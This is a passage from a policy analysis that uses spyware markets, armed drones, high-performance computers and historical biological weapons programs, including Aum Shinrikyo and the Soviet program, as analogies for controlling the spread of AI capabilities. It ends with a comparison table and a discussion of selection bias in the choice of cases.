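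Governments can also buy hacking tools commercially. The Carnegie Endowment found that at least 74 governments contracted with companies for spyware or digital forensics technology between 2011 and 2023. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Global Inventory of Commercial Spyware & Digital Forensics*, define digital forensics as physical tools for breaking into a device and extracting its data. Police usually need the phone in hand to use these tools, so not all 74 governments gained the ability to hack people remotely.

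The count also dates from early 2023, and it combines 12 years of contracts, so it does not show how fast the number of buyers grew. Feldstein and Kot relied on news reports and the work of research and advocacy groups, which probably missed some secret purchases. Estimates of the market's size are less reliable. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that a widely quoted figure of $12 billion does not seem to have a rigorous source.

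According to the Carnegie Endowment, the spyware industry kept growing despite surveillance scandals, many of them linked to Pegasus, a product of the Israeli company NSO Group. Carnegie attributes this growth to strong demand from governments and private clients and to inconsistent political will in democracies. The United States put NSO on the Entity List in 2021, which limited the company's access to American technology, but other vendors kept selling.

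Spyware resembles a hosted AI model more than a downloaded one. A buyer usually depends on the vendor for new exploits as phone makers fix the old ones, so the vendor can cut off a customer, and a government can put pressure on the vendor. Neither option exists for a leaked exploit. The spyware market suggests that exporters can keep some control over an AI capability by selling access that needs constant renewal, but that sellers will often choose revenue over control.

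### Biological weapons and knowledge that is hard to write down

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The cult had also tried for years to make biological weapons, and released botulinum toxin and anthrax bacteria in Japan without causing any known deaths. It was wealthy and had its own laboratories and scientifically trained members.

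*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's chemical and biological weapons programs. It draws on extensive interviews with key cult members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. He said a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, but a biologist needs a "hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

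Scholars use the term tacit knowledge for skill that people get by doing a task, usually beside someone who already can, and that they cannot fully put into writing. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in biological weapons at George Mason University, uses past programs, including the American and Soviet ones, to argue that gathering the right information and even the right experts does not guarantee a weapon. The people also have to work together in a way that lets them pass on skills and solve problems.

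She argues that an organization can waste the knowledge it has. According to reviews published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, her later book also considers foreign help and the capacity to absorb it, managers who can fit the parts of a large program together, support from political leaders, and resources. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led scientists to concentrate on "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results.

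The Soviet biological weapons program achieved less than its size would suggest, but it was still dangerous. It employed tens of thousands of people and continued after Moscow signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Its worst known harm came from an accident, as one would expect from Sagan's argument about nuclear organizations. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

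Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI will remove the barrier to making biological weapons. She argues that new tools require new kinds of expertise to solve the problems they create (George Mason University, 2024). Since the 1980s, people have predicted that one biological technique after another would let amateurs make weapons, but weapons programs have kept stalling because of problems with skill and organization.

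On the other hand, much of the knowledge that people call tacit may simply never have been written down. AISI's written tests suggest that leading models could answer a beginner's questions for hours, giving some of the help an experienced colleague would have given. A downloaded model may also matter more to a secret group than to an ordinary student. Aum could not safely ask outside specialists why its work was failing, but a group today could ask a model on its own computer without being reported to the police.

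The laboratory trial of novices found no clear benefit from AI models of mid-2025, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. But it tested individuals on a set of tasks, while her theory is mainly about organizations that work for years. A group whose leaders punish bad news might still fail even with good advice from a model. A better test would compare teams with and without current models on a harmless project that takes months, and record whether the teams that failed lacked technical skill or good management.

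### Comparing the four

| | Holders over time | What drove the spread | Effect of controls | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computers | A few machines worldwide before the 1990s; clusters in many countries by 2000 | Faster ordinary processors and ways to link them | Some delay for the largest single machines, little for clusters | Never measured |
| Armed drones | 3 countries before 2011, 21 by 2019 | Chinese exports, demand from wars | Probably some delay until China began to sell | Deadly strikes in several wars, no total |
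| Hacking tools | EternalBlue: one agency, then anyone; spyware and forensics: at least 74 governments by early 2023 | Theft, free copying, willing vendors | None on the leaked exploit, little visible on spyware | Hospitals disrupted, billions in losses, surveillance scandals |
| Biological weapons | No reliable count; a few state programs and Aum's | Little spread | Hard to separate from lack of skill | More than 60 dead at Sverdlovsk, none known from Aum's biological attacks |

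These cases were chosen because they resemble AI, so they are a poor sample for judging export controls in general. Three of the four spread widely, but technologies that spread attract more attention than those that don't. Lewis, who is skeptical of export controls, names designs for military jet engine components as one of their few successes, and notes that those controls covered the know-how for building the parts as well as the products. Including jet engines in the comparison would make controls look more effective. It would also suggest that AI companies' engineers and unpublished methods deserve as much protection as chips.

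The choice of dates matters too. The drone data begin in 1994, and the number of holders stayed at three or fewer for the first 17 of their 26 years, so an account that ended in 2010 would have made American restraint look successful. The count also depends on whether it includes development programs and unarmed drones. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* reports more than 30 countries with armed drones or programs to develop them, and at least 90 with unarmed ones.

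Secrecy biases the record of biological weapons programs. Aum's program is known in detail because the cult attacked a subway with sarin, a chemical weapon, and the police arrested its leaders. Groups that gave up early left little trace, and a state that succeeded in secret would not be counted as a success. So few cases are known that one undiscovered program could change the lesson drawn from them.

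A fairer test would start from a list drawn up before the outcome was known, such as every item on CoCom's 1980 control list, and count the countries that had each item ten and twenty years later. The test would then include both the technologies that became widely available through ordinary markets and those that stayed rare, in their true proportions.
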